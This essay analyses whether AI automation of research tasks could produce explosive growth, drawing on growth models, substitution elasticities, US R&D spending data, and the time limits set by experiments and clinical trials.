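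Whether researchers can get around a bottleneck by changing direction depends on the goal. A biologist who moves from a problem that needs slow experiments to one that AI can help with may publish more, but the first problem is no closer to a solution. The move still contributes to economic growth if the new problem is about as valuable, but it may not help at all if the goal is to cure a particular cancer. Long-run σ is therefore likely to be higher for broad goals than for narrow ones.

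Reorganisation can also create new work for people. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall observes that computing transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a high share of the field's important tasks. New tools let physicists attempt previously impossible experiments, which created new tasks.

Companies also may not reorganise in the way that produces the most knowledge. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that choose between combining closely related ideas, which is easier, and combining distant ones, which is riskier but can lead to larger advances. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms can at first attempt more distant combinations. But their competitors also innovate faster, so each new product earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Beyond a certain level of automation, this can lead firms back to safer,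 incremental work. The model assumes a σ of one, so it doesn't test how easily tasks replace one another, but it gives a reason why easier substitution may not bring equally large benefits.

Growiec and colleagues use data covering half a century, long enough for laboratories to reorganise around computers, and their preferred estimates are still below one. This supports part of the objection, since long-run σ may well be above the 0.5 that Jones uses, but there is little sign that time alone turns complements into substitutes. Even below one, a higher σ would make a large difference. If machines became a hundred times better than today's and took over 90 percent of people's research tasks, the pace of research would rise 59-fold with a σ of 0.5 and nearly 200-fold with a σ of 0.75.

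## When the unautomated share keeps shrinking

The ceilings calculated so far assume a fixed division of tasks between people and machines, but historically that division has kept moving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no further tasks, US business would have lost about 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. People barely got better at the tasks they kept, while the productivity of machines grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster, so most of the gain came from handing tasks to machines. The estimate is rough, because they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks machines took over in which year, and it covers business as a whole, not research. Still, the result is what we would expect from the ceilings.

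### A constant fraction each year

Aghion and colleagues consider a simple case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. If the fraction is 5 percent, people still do half of all tasks after about 14 years and a tenth after 45, and their share never reaches zero. A research staff of constant size concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of people working on each remaining task grows exponentially.

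Let m be the rate at which the unautomated share shrinks. The ceiling on research effort, S · (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)), then grows at the rate n + m/(1 − σ), where n is again the growth rate of the number of researchers. Technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so in the long run:

growth rate of A = r · [ n + m/(1 − σ) ]

With a constant number of researchers and no automation, growth would eventually approach zero. With σ at 0.5 and r at 0.32, technology instead grows by about 3.3 percent a year indefinitely if machines take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If the number of researchers also grows by 3.75 percent a year, as in the earlier example, technology grows by about 4.5 percent a year, compared with 1.2 percent without automation.

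Automating a fixed share of tasks could not produce this growth effect with σ below one. The ceiling rises by the same percentage every year, so growth does not explode. The result also requires machine work to grow faster than the ceiling, so that machines do not become the scarce input.

Aghion and colleagues simulate the same process for the production of goods. Machines end up doing nearly all tasks, but only about a third of all income goes to the machines' owners. The machines' output becomes so cheap that the few tasks left to people still account for the other two thirds. The number of tasks people still do is therefore a poor guide to how much those tasks limit total output.

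### How fast the share must shrink for growth to explode

Growth can explode only if research effort keeps responding strongly to AI labour, the research work that machines do. That response weakens as people become scarcer relative to AI labour. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

The formula for research effort from the fixed-share case shows how strong the dampening is. It adds a term for machines to a term for people, and dividing one by the other gives:

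machine term / human term = [ (a/(1 − a)) / (K/S)^(1−σ) ]^(1/σ)

K is now the amount of AI labour. If the machine and human terms are equal, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.5 percent. If the machine term is a ninth of the human term, the same increase raises it by 0.1 percent.

Growth in AI labour per human researcher, K/S, makes this quotient smaller, and automation makes it larger. The quotient holds steady or rises if the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks, (1 − a)/a, falls at least (1 − σ) times as fast as K/S grows. Davidson and colleagues give this as the condition under which an explosion survives complementary tasks. Research effort then ends up growing as fast as AI labour, just as it would if machines did everything. The condition only removes the dampening, so growth explodes only if the feedback would have been strong enough without it. (Their sector-by-sector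 calibration sets σ to one, so it has no dampening to begin with.)

Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI labour per researcher doubles every year. The ratio must then shrink each year by a factor of the square root of two, or about 29 percent. If AI labour per researcher instead grows tenfold every year, the ratio must shrink each year by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 68 percent.

| σ | Required yearly fall in the ratio if AI labour per researcher doubles each year | Required yearly fall if it grows tenfold each year |
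|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 44% |

If people and machines each do half of all tasks at the start, and the ratio of human to machine tasks falls by 29 percent a year, people do 15 percent of tasks after five years, 3 percent after ten and 0.1 percent after twenty. If the ratio falls by 68 percent a year, people do 0.3 percent of tasks after five years.

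Growth may still be fast even if automation is too slow to meet the condition. Suppose AI labour doubles every year because companies keep buying chips, but the ratio falls by only 10 percent a year. With σ at 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, research effort eventually grows by about 23 percent a year. With r at 0.32, technology grows by almost 7 percent a year, more than five times the historical rate.

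### Automation that speeds up with technology

During an explosion, AI labour doubles in less and less time. The ratio must fall by 29 percent with each doubling, so it must fall by a larger percentage each year. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, automation will eventually be too slow.

But automation should speed up with technological progress rather than proceed at a fixed rate, because machines take over tasks as technology improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this into a model of AI research with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff. Each time technology improves by 1 percent, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The share never reaches zero, yet technology can still become infinite in finite time. An explosion therefore doesn't require full automation,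 even when σ is below one, as long as the unautomated share keeps shrinking towards zero.

Tadepalli derives two requirements, and both must hold. If technology is measured by the efficiency of AI software, so that AI labour doubles whenever A doubles, they are:

r > 1 and μ > (1 − σ)/r

The requirement on r is the same as in the benchmark where machines do every task. The requirement on μ ensures that the ceiling also rises fast enough. Exceeding one requirement does not make up for missing the other. Similarly, in Benjamin Jones's model, neither better machines nor wider automation could achieve much alone.

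The requirement on μ is weaker than the condition from Davidson and colleagues. With σ at 0.5 and r at 2, the unautomated share must shrink by 16 percent for each doubling of AI labour, instead of about 29 percent. When r is 2, research effort can grow somewhat more slowly than AI labour and still outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The two conditions nearly coincide if r is only slightly above one, because research effort must then grow almost as fast as AI labour.

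### A task that machines never take over

Explosive growth in both models depends on the unautomated share approaching zero. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if people permanently keep even one task, that task eventually ends the explosion. The ceiling then stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find.

How much happens before then depends on the size of that task and on σ. The table uses the formulas above to show how many times larger than the human workforce AI labour is when growth stops accelerating. It assumes that chips and human staff are fixed, that AI labour initially equals human researchers' labour, and that machines can do all but a small share of tasks.

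| Share of tasks people keep forever | σ near zero | σ = 0.5, r = 1.2 | σ = 0.5, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 16 times | 81 times |
| 1% | 99 times | 2,000 times | 9,800 times |
| 0.1% | 999 times | 200,000 times | 1 million times |

The stock of chips is fixed, so all of this growth comes from software. The table therefore also shows how many times more efficient the software has become. With 1 percent of tasks remaining, σ at 0.5 and r at 2, AI software becomes almost ten thousand times more efficient before the acceleration ends. The remaining tasks are still a bottleneck, but they take effect too late to offer much reassurance to anyone worried about an explosion. If σ is near zero, the same 1 percent stops the acceleration after a roughly hundredfold gain.

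Software can become much more efficient without its growth speeding up much. If λ is 0.5, growth in the ten-thousandfold case peaks at about five times its initial rate. Software that doubled in efficiency every year at the start would improve ten-thousandfold in a little under seven years, compared with 13 at a constant pace. If r is 1.2, software still improves two-thousandfold before the acceleration ends, but its growth rate stays less than 25% above its initial level, which would not look like an explosion.

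Ord makes a related point about explosive models in general. Such a model can describe most of the rise even if it stops fitting reality after a short time, because most of the rise happens in that time. Exponential growth is often the early part of an S-shaped curve, and faster-than-exponential growth could likewise level off many orders of magnitude above where it started.

A task may stay with people even if machines could do it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, mention priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work society may choose to reserve for people. In research, a rule requiring a human committee to approve every trial on patients would have the same effect. Because these limits are choices, people could remove them if the downsides of waiting became serious enough.

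Physical limits are harder to remove. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and cannot exceed a limit set by thermodynamics. Even if machines do all the work in such a task, they may be unable to get better at it. More machines can then raise output, but better software cannot. Such a task could therefore stop an explosion driven by software alone, but not necessarily one in which the amount of hardware also grows.

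### Whether the last tasks are the hardest

Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important to the economics of AI but argue that fast enough automation can offset them. On this view, a bottleneck delays an explosion without preventing it, and the delay may make the eventual acceleration more abrupt. Suppose machines can do only 90 percent of research tasks for years while AI labour grows to a thousand times the human staff. With σ at 0.5, research effort is about 93 times what the humans could do alone, and further AI labour adds very little. If a breakthrough then lets machines do 99 percent of tasks with the same chips, research effort immediately rises tenfold.

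Automating the remaining human tasks also becomes more profitable as other work becomes cheap, because those tasks take up more of the budget. AI researchers can work on automating them too.

Sceptics reply that profit has always drawn effort to automating expensive human tasks, yet growth has not exploded. In Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth accelerates slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but only around 2060, after machines have taken over the last tasks that hold back output. Charles Jones also concludes that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of such tasks, which delays the large gains.

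Much of this dispute is about dates. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wider disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Two people who expect an explosion in 2035 and 2060 may agree about the mechanism and disagree only about how fast machines learn new tasks.

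The deeper disagreement is about whether automation can keep pace until no tasks remain. Companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first, so the remaining ones are harder than average. The outcome depends on how quickly difficulty rises as the number of remaining tasks falls. Korinek and Suh model this by ranking tasks according to how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold, which rises exponentially over time.

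The result depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If the share of tasks above a given level of complexity follows a Pareto distribution, each doubling of that level leaves the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If that fraction is half and the complexity that machines can handle doubles every year, machines take over half of the remaining tasks every year. This reproduces the constant-fraction case of Aghion and colleagues. It can also meet the condition for an explosion, provided that the complexity machines can handle keeps pace with AI labour. With σ at 0.5, each doubling of AI labour must remove at least 29 percent of the remaining tasks, so a distribution that removes half is more than enough.

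If very complex tasks are more common than this, each doubling removes a smaller fraction than the one before. Automation might then meet the condition for many years but fail to meet it at the end. Past success at automating tasks would not reveal the problem, because it would appear only among tasks not yet automated.

Korinek and Suh also consider a distribution of task complexity with an upper limit. The human brain has finite computing capacity, so there may be a most complex task that people can do. Once machines pass that level, no human tasks remain. In their simulations of the whole economy, reaching this point within five or twenty years makes growth roughly ten times faster than in the constant-fraction case. They simulate an intermediate scenario too, in which AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks, perhaps most cognitive work, and a long series of harder tasks remains.

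The argument from the brain is persuasive for tasks that consist of thinking. If people can do them with a finite amount of computation, machines with far more probably could too, eventually, although someone would still have to work out how to write the software. Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates that recent automation of AI research has probably been fast enough, with the efficiency of AI labour closer to the limit. But this estimate depends on tasks far beyond the reach of current systems following the same distribution as shorter ones.

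The argument works less well for tasks that are slow or expensive for reasons other than computational complexity. A cell culture might take three weeks to grow, even though a technician can look after it with little thought. Passing the brain's computing capacity does not make the cells grow faster, though smarter machines may find a way to avoid the experiment or run a thousand cultures at once.

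## What research spending pays for

To grow cells, a laboratory needs an incubator, growth medium, a building, a technician to look after the cells and someone to plan the experiment. AI software can directly replace only the cognitive labour, meaning work that consists of thinking, reading, writing and coding, with no physical action. Research budgets give a rough idea of cognitive labour's share.

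The most detailed figures come from an annual survey of US companies by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency. Companies spent $722 billion on research and development (R&D) in the United States in 2023 (NCSES, *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*) and $765 billion in 2024 (SSTI, *Useful Stats*). Nearly four fifths of the 2023 money went into development, or turning existing knowledge into new or better products, so these budgets paid for engineering more than basic science.

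### Costs by industry

NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* breaks down the costs for 2022. In the table below, labour includes salaries, benefits, stock-based pay and temporary staff. Equipment and buildings include small purchases, rent and depreciation, which is the yearly loss in value of things a company owns. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Industry | Labour | Equipment and buildings | Materials and supplies | Services, licences and other costs |
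|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 68% | 6% | 7% | 19% |
| Drugs | 54% | 6% | 9% | 30% |
| Computer chips and other electronic components | 64% | 7% | 10% | 20% |
| Software publishing | 80% | 3% | 2% | 14% |
| Motor vehicles | 63% | 5% | 10% | 21% |

Labour is the largest cost in every row, but not in every industry. Producers of metals such as steel and aluminium spend 51 percent of their research budgets on materials and 38 percent on labour, presumably because testing a new alloy uses up a lot of metal.

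The last column is hard to interpret because most of it is a category that NCSES calls "other", which makes up 15 percent of spending across all industries and 21 percent in drugs. The figures may also include some spending that is not research. NCSES reports that, for the 2023 survey, some companies stopped counting costs that did not meet the official definition of R&D, which noticeably lowered the total.

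Software and biotechnology dominate corporate research spending in the United States, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026). Many people expect AI to affect the two fields very differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that abundant AI labour will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. The budgets are consistent with this prediction, but labour's 54 percent share in drugs looks high for an industry that depends heavily on physical tests. This is partly because the table leaves out much of the testing, and partly because many employees work with their hands.

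### Testing that companies buy from others

The table covers only research that companies carry out themselves. If a drug company pays a contractor to test a molecule in animals or to run a clinical trial, the payment doesn't appear in the drug company's costs.

NCSES does record such payments for very small companies, in *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost*. In 2023, biotechnology companies with five to nine employees spent 43 percent of their research budgets on work by others and 32 percent on their own staff. For those with one to four employees, both shares were about 35 percent. Companies of similar size that design computer systems spent only 5 percent on outside research and 76 percent on their own staff. Large drug companies probably buy in a smaller share than small biotechnology companies do, because a five-person company can't run its own animal facility.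 Even so, a company's payroll is a poor guide to what its research requires.

A company that buys a test from a contractor still pays for labour, because the contractor has to pay its staff. In 2023, labour made up 61 percent of the cost of research that US companies performed with outside money, such as from the government or other companies, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*. Some of a trial contractor's labour is physical, such as nurses drawing blood and technicians handling samples.

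### How much of the labour is cognitive

The wage bill overstates cognitive labour for the same reason. NCSES reports that US companies employed 2.1 million people in R&D in 2023. Scientists, engineers and their managers made up 68 percent of this workforce, technicians 24 percent, and clerical and other support staff 9 percent. Only 7 percent had a PhD.

If all these people cost the same, scientists, engineers and managers would account for about 46 percent of research spending, compared with 68 percent for all labour. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since technicians usually earn less. But scientists and engineers also do physical work, such as running chemical reactions or driving prototype cars on test tracks. If such work took a quarter of their time, their cognitive labour would account for about 35 percent of spending. The quarter is only an illustration, because the survey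 counts jobs, not hours.

Spending on cognitive work can be difficult to separate from other research spending because one salary can pay for both. A physician in a drug trial, for example, reads scans, which is cognitive work, and examines patients, which is not. Technicians and clerks also do cognitive work when they keep records or schedule tests, and AI could take over some of that.

Cognitive labour plausibly makes up between a third and two thirds of business research spending overall. The share must be higher in software, where hardly anyone does physical work. If half of the drug industry's labour is physical, its cognitive share is 27 percent, about a third of the share in software. The two industries would then differ much more in their cognitive shares than in the shares they spend on payroll.

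### Why estimates of the capital share differ

Jones estimates from US and OECD figures that two thirds of research spending goes to labour and one third to machines. Besiroglu and colleagues put capital's share at only 3 to 20 percent, depending on the field. The two estimates are compatible because they count different things.

Besiroglu and colleagues used a survey of American universities and counted only equipment and software as capital. These made up about 4 percent of direct spending on academic research, and about 6 percent in science and engineering. The share was 14 percent in chemistry and 15 percent in physics and materials science. The paper also cites a study of Belgian companies in which capital's share was below 15 percent.

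In the NCSES figures for US companies, equipment and buildings account for 6 percent of spending, well within this range. Labour accounts for 68 percent, close to Jones's two thirds. The remaining quarter goes to materials, services, licences and unclassified costs. Jones's model treats these as machines, while Besiroglu and colleagues leave them out of capital. If only the 6 percent counts as machines, Jones's upper limit on the gain from perfect machines falls from 2.25 times to 1.14 times.

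Accounting rules also slightly understate capital's share of research spending. When a company buys a microscope that will last ten years, NCSES counts only the yearly depreciation as a research cost, not the purchase price. In 2023 companies bought $38 billion of long-lived assets for research and recorded about $27 billion of depreciation. Counting purchases instead of depreciation would raise capital's share by less than two percentage points. The difference would be much larger for a company whose purchases were growing quickly.

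Equipment can matter a lot even when it takes up little of the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research by Helmers and Overman on the Diamond Light Source, a British facility that produces intense X-rays for studying materials and molecules. After it opened, scientists nearby published more than scientists elsewhere in the country.

### AI companies

Computing has become the main research cost at the companies that train the largest AI models, which is unusual even in the technology industry. In 2022, information companies in the NCSES category that includes web search and internet publishing spent 82 percent of their research budgets on labour and 10 percent on equipment and buildings. Stock-based pay made up about a quarter of their total research spending.

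AI research was already unusually capital-intensive before the current boom. Besiroglu and colleagues studied the computing costs, staff and results of 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated that a company doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering. Multiplying capital's 6 percent share of university research budgets by five would give such a company a share of about 30 percent, while multiplying the ratio of capital to other spending would give about a quarter.

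The share has almost certainly risen since. The computing power used to train leading models grew by about 4.5 times a year between 2010 and early 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Even if the price of computing had halved every two years, the cost of the largest training runs would have more than tripled each year. Companies cannot triple their research staff every year for long, so computing takes up a growing part of the budget.

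Official statistics are slow to reflect this. Information companies bought only $7.8 billion of long-lived research assets in 2023, slightly less than the drug industry. This may be partly because the same data centre often serves both customers and researchers, and companies have to decide how much of it to count as research. Companies that rent computing do not buy the chips, so their spending appears under a different heading.

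Like the wage bill, the computing bill combines different kinds of input. Experimental compute runs experiments, such as training a small model to test a new method. Inference compute runs the AI systems that do research work, such as writing the code for that experiment. The same chip can do either. As AI systems take over research work, spending on cognitive labour moves from salaries to inference compute. A falling share for salaries would then not mean that research needed less cognitive labour. Measuring how much a company spends on cognitive labour would require separating the two uses of computing.

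### What a spending share can and cannot tell

As in Jones's model, a small increase in any input raises output in proportion to that input's share of spending, if the laboratory spends its money well. For example, if cognitive labour makes up 70 percent of the budget, a 1 percent increase in cognitive labour raises research output by about 0.7 percent. This holds for any σ above zero.

For large changes it is not enough. Let s be cognitive labour's share of spending at the start, and x the factor by which its quantity increases while all other inputs stay the same. Output then rises by this multiple:

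gain = [ s · x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is one, the gain is x^s. The table gives the results for a share of 70 percent, which is about what the surveys suggest if all labour is treated as cognitive.

| Increase in cognitive labour | Gain in output, σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 11 | 25 |
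| 1,000 times | 3.3 | 20 | 126 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 37 | no limit |

Doubling cognitive labour has almost the same effect in all three columns. From the same starting budget, a thousandfold increase produces a 126-fold gain if σ is 1 but a 3.3-fold gain if σ is 0.5. People who expect AI to transform research and people who expect a modest improvement can therefore cite the same spending data.

A thousandfold increase is more plausible than it may sound. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. If this continued after AI matched human researchers, the lower rows of the table would soon become relevant.

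The result also depends on the true share of cognitive labour, though less than on σ. If the share is 35 percent instead of 70, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour multiplies output by 11 with σ at one and by 1.5 with σ at 0.5. The share also varies by industry, with a similar effect. Even if one generously counts all labour as cognitive, the same increase multiplies output in drug research by 42 with σ at one and by 2.2 with σ at 0.5. In software, it multiplies output by 257 and 5.1, respectively.

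Suppose an AI company spends 30 percent of its research budget on cognitive labour and the rest on experimental compute. A thousandfold increase in cognitive labour alone would raise output about 8 times if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 1, and 1.4 times if σ is 0.5. If σ is 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI laboratories, output would rise about 150 times. A small budget share for cognitive labour therefore does not by itself show that compute limits AI research.

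Besiroglu and colleagues assume a σ of one, which keeps each input's share of spending constant and lets them draw long-run conclusions from those shares. They calculate that if deep learning spread throughout research, US productivity growth would be 1.7 to 2 times its average over the past 70 years. If σ were below one, the same spending shares would not support a permanent rise in growth.

An input's share of spending also doesn't measure how badly research would suffer without it. Materials make up only 7 percent of research spending, but a chemist without chemicals can't run any reactions. The share is small because materials are cheap and plentiful. If research sped up so much that suppliers couldn't keep up, the price of materials would rise, and their share of spending could rise too.

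Changes in a share over time are more informative, if prices have also changed. Suppose AI made cognitive labour a hundred times cheaper and laboratories had time to adjust their budgets. If σ is one, cognitive labour would still account for 70 percent of spending. If σ is 0.75, its share would fall to 42 percent, and if σ is 0.5, to 19 percent. The comparison would have to include both salaries and inference compute, and exclude changes in stock-based pay that only reflect the company's share price.

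The historical figures are of little help in estimating σ. Labour's share of US business research spending was about two thirds in the 2010s survey data that Jones uses, and 68 percent in 2022. But cognitive labour had not become much cheaper by then, so the share would have stayed roughly constant whatever the value of σ.

The 3.3-fold limit also assumes that laboratories cannot get more of anything else. If cognitive labour became practically free, a single laboratory could spend the savings on everything else, as in Jones's model, and buy 3.3 times as much of it. With σ at 0.5, its output could then rise about 11-fold. For every laboratory to do the same, manufacturers would have to make more than three times as many instruments, and hospitals would need room for more than three times as many trial patients.

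## Experiments that take a fixed amount of time

A calendar-time constraint is a step that takes a minimum time however much labour or money goes into it. For example, more hospital places would let drug companies test more drugs at once, but a trial that follows each patient for five years would still take at least five years.

Biology has many such steps. Human cells divide about once a day, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*. Putting a new piece of DNA into cells takes up to a week because it involves several steps that each last from a few hours to a day. Animal experiments can take months, and human studies can take years or decades.

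Researchers in other sciences have to wait too. A plant breeder needs ten years to see how a new wheat variety copes with ten winters. An engineer can heat a plastic to make it age faster, but has to assume that heat does the same damage as decades of ordinary use. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and sent the first beams around it in 2008.

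The minimum time often depends on the method. Biologists usually copy DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that divides about every 20 minutes. McCarty suggests switching to a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, and estimates that doubling the growth rate would shorten many experiments by a day or two. Breeders can grow several generations of wheat a year under artificial light, although these conditions don't show how the plants survive a real winter.

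### Where the years go in drug development

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage, Phase 2 tests effectiveness and side effects, and Phase 3 compares the drug with standard treatments, as Our World in Data's *Average clinical trial study length, by phase* (2026) explains. The time from Phase 1 to approval rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *Clinical Trial Delays* puts the average phase at roughly 2.7 to 3.8 years, with further gaps between phases. Cancer drugs took almost 12 years and other drugs almost eight, according to older Tufts University figures in CenterWatch's *Oncology Trials Outpacing Rest of the Field in Complexity and Duration*.

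Biology accounts for only part of this time. The final trials of drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, follow patients for three to five years because doctors have to wait for enough fractures to occur. But hospitals first have to find suitable patients who agree to take part, which took a median of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that cancer trials recruited faster despite the overall increase, but made up a larger share of the total.

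Drugs often sit untested between trials. The average gap between Phase 2 and Phase 3 grew from 12 months in 2008–2013 to 21.6 months in 2014–2018, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed*. Company executives blamed slow exchanges with regulators, poor information for making decisions, and failure to plan ahead for tasks such as making the next trial's supplies. The IQVIA Institute found that intervals between trials grew by another three months in 2025.

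Regulation also causes some of the delay within trials, but nobody seems to have measured how much. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials, and the regulator only needs to be notified. Industry leaders told Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, that patients there receive their first doses about twice as quickly as in the United States. Official schedules can delay even urgent decisions. A key meeting of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that this may have been because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

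Three trials with the median recruitment time and one gap of 21.6 months add up to 5.9 years. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples, and it is probably too high because Phase 1 trials usually need few patients. Still, recruitment and idle time seem to take up a large part of the ten years.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which Jones applies to research tasks, gives the most that a project can gain if some of its time is fixed. Let f be the share of time that nobody can compress, and suppose that AI makes everything else k times faster. Then:

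speed-up = 1 / [ f + (1 − f)/k ]

As k grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/f. If six years of a ten-year project are fixed, the project still takes six years even if everything else is instant, so it finishes at most 1.67 times as fast.

| Fixed years in a ten-year project | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
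| 4 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 10 |

How much AI could speed up drug development depends on which steps it can shorten. Suppose development takes ten years, including six for recruitment and the gaps between trial phases. If those six years stayed the same, development could be at most 1.67 times as fast, even if everything else were instant. If AI eliminated those six years but everything else took as long as before, development would be 2.5 times as fast.

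The law sets a stricter limit than Jones's model because a laboratory can shift money from one task to another but cannot do the same with time. For example, a year saved on data analysis does not shorten a five-year follow-up.

Faster design has a limited effect on how soon a drug reaches patients. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who hopes to cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. But they warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time. If design and laboratory work took five years and trials took ten, making design and laboratory work instant would get the drug to patients only 1.5 times as fast.

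### Delay and output

Amdahl's law limits how soon a project finishes, but not how many projects finish each year. If projects start at a steady rate, the two are related by a simple formula:

results per year = projects under way / years per project

If a thousand projects are running at any time and each takes ten years, they produce a hundred results a year. Cutting each project to six years raises output to about 167 results a year. Running ten thousand ten-year projects at a time raises it to a thousand, but the extra results only start to arrive after a decade.

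Running more projects at once does not save time when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Three six-year experiments in sequence take 18 years. Researchers can sometimes save time by starting the later experiments before they know the earlier results. If each experiment has ten possible outcomes and each outcome calls for a different next experiment, running all three stages at once takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments instead of three. This works only if researchers can list the outcomes in advance and the later experiments need nothing physical from the earlier ones, such as a new strain of mice.

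Output matters most when results are useful on their own, as with drugs for unrelated diseases or crop varieties for different regions. Delay is a bigger problem when researchers have to learn from one attempt before making the next, as with a treatment for ageing that fails for unknown reasons, and it also matters to anyone who is already ill.

Delay also affects explosive growth, because each advance has to help produce the next. A minimum time per round rules out infinite growth, as Ord points out, but not very fast growth. If every round takes six years, technology grows by an average of 12 percent a year when each round doubles its level, and by 47 percent when each round raises it tenfold. Once rounds are as short as possible, growth keeps accelerating only if each round brings a larger gain than the last. In AI research, the time it takes to train a model is a delay of this kind.

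Higher output also requires more of every step, including the slow ones. *Uneven Frontiers*, a report by the investment firm a16z, finds that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled over the past decade, while US approvals have stayed at about 50 a year. It concludes that trials and development have been the main bottleneck. The comparison is suggestive, but candidates that entered trials recently would not have been approved yet. The candidate count also includes drugs still in development, so it rises when development takes longer.

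The cost of developing a drug has risen for decades. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law because it is Moore's law in reverse. According to Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, Jack Scannell, who studies the trend, found that it continued through the rise of biotechnology, the sequencing of the human genome and the first AI tools for drug discovery. Scannell says that discovering a drug costs 100 times as much as in 1950. But earlier tools each sped up only some steps, so this history is weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly all of a biologist's work.

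### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", accepts that intelligence alone has limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits take time to change. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do much better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

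Even so, Amodei predicts that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, running in millions of copies, would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. The argument starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes. Amodei thinks cleverer researchers could make at least ten times as many, because:

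- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than lucky searching.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- Successful projects often started out small and unpromising, so money does not seem to have been the main limit.
- Most do not depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

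This is a reasonable argument that biology is short of ideas as well as experiments. The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because some of those 25 years went into experiments on what the system does in bacteria. People also remember discoveries someone could have made earlier and forget the many ideas that looked just as good but failed.

The essay also relies on the difference between delay and output. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require at least 100 times the normal pace, but one year leaves time for very few rounds of slow experiments, compared with several in a decade.

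In medicine, the number of rounds depends mainly on how long clinical trials take. If they still took ten years, a drug that entered its first trial at the start of the decade would win approval at the end, with no time for a second attempt. Amodei expects the whole process to shrink to about a year, because much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so a study must be huge to distinguish the benefit from chance. The COVID vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months.

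Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. But companies still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for results.

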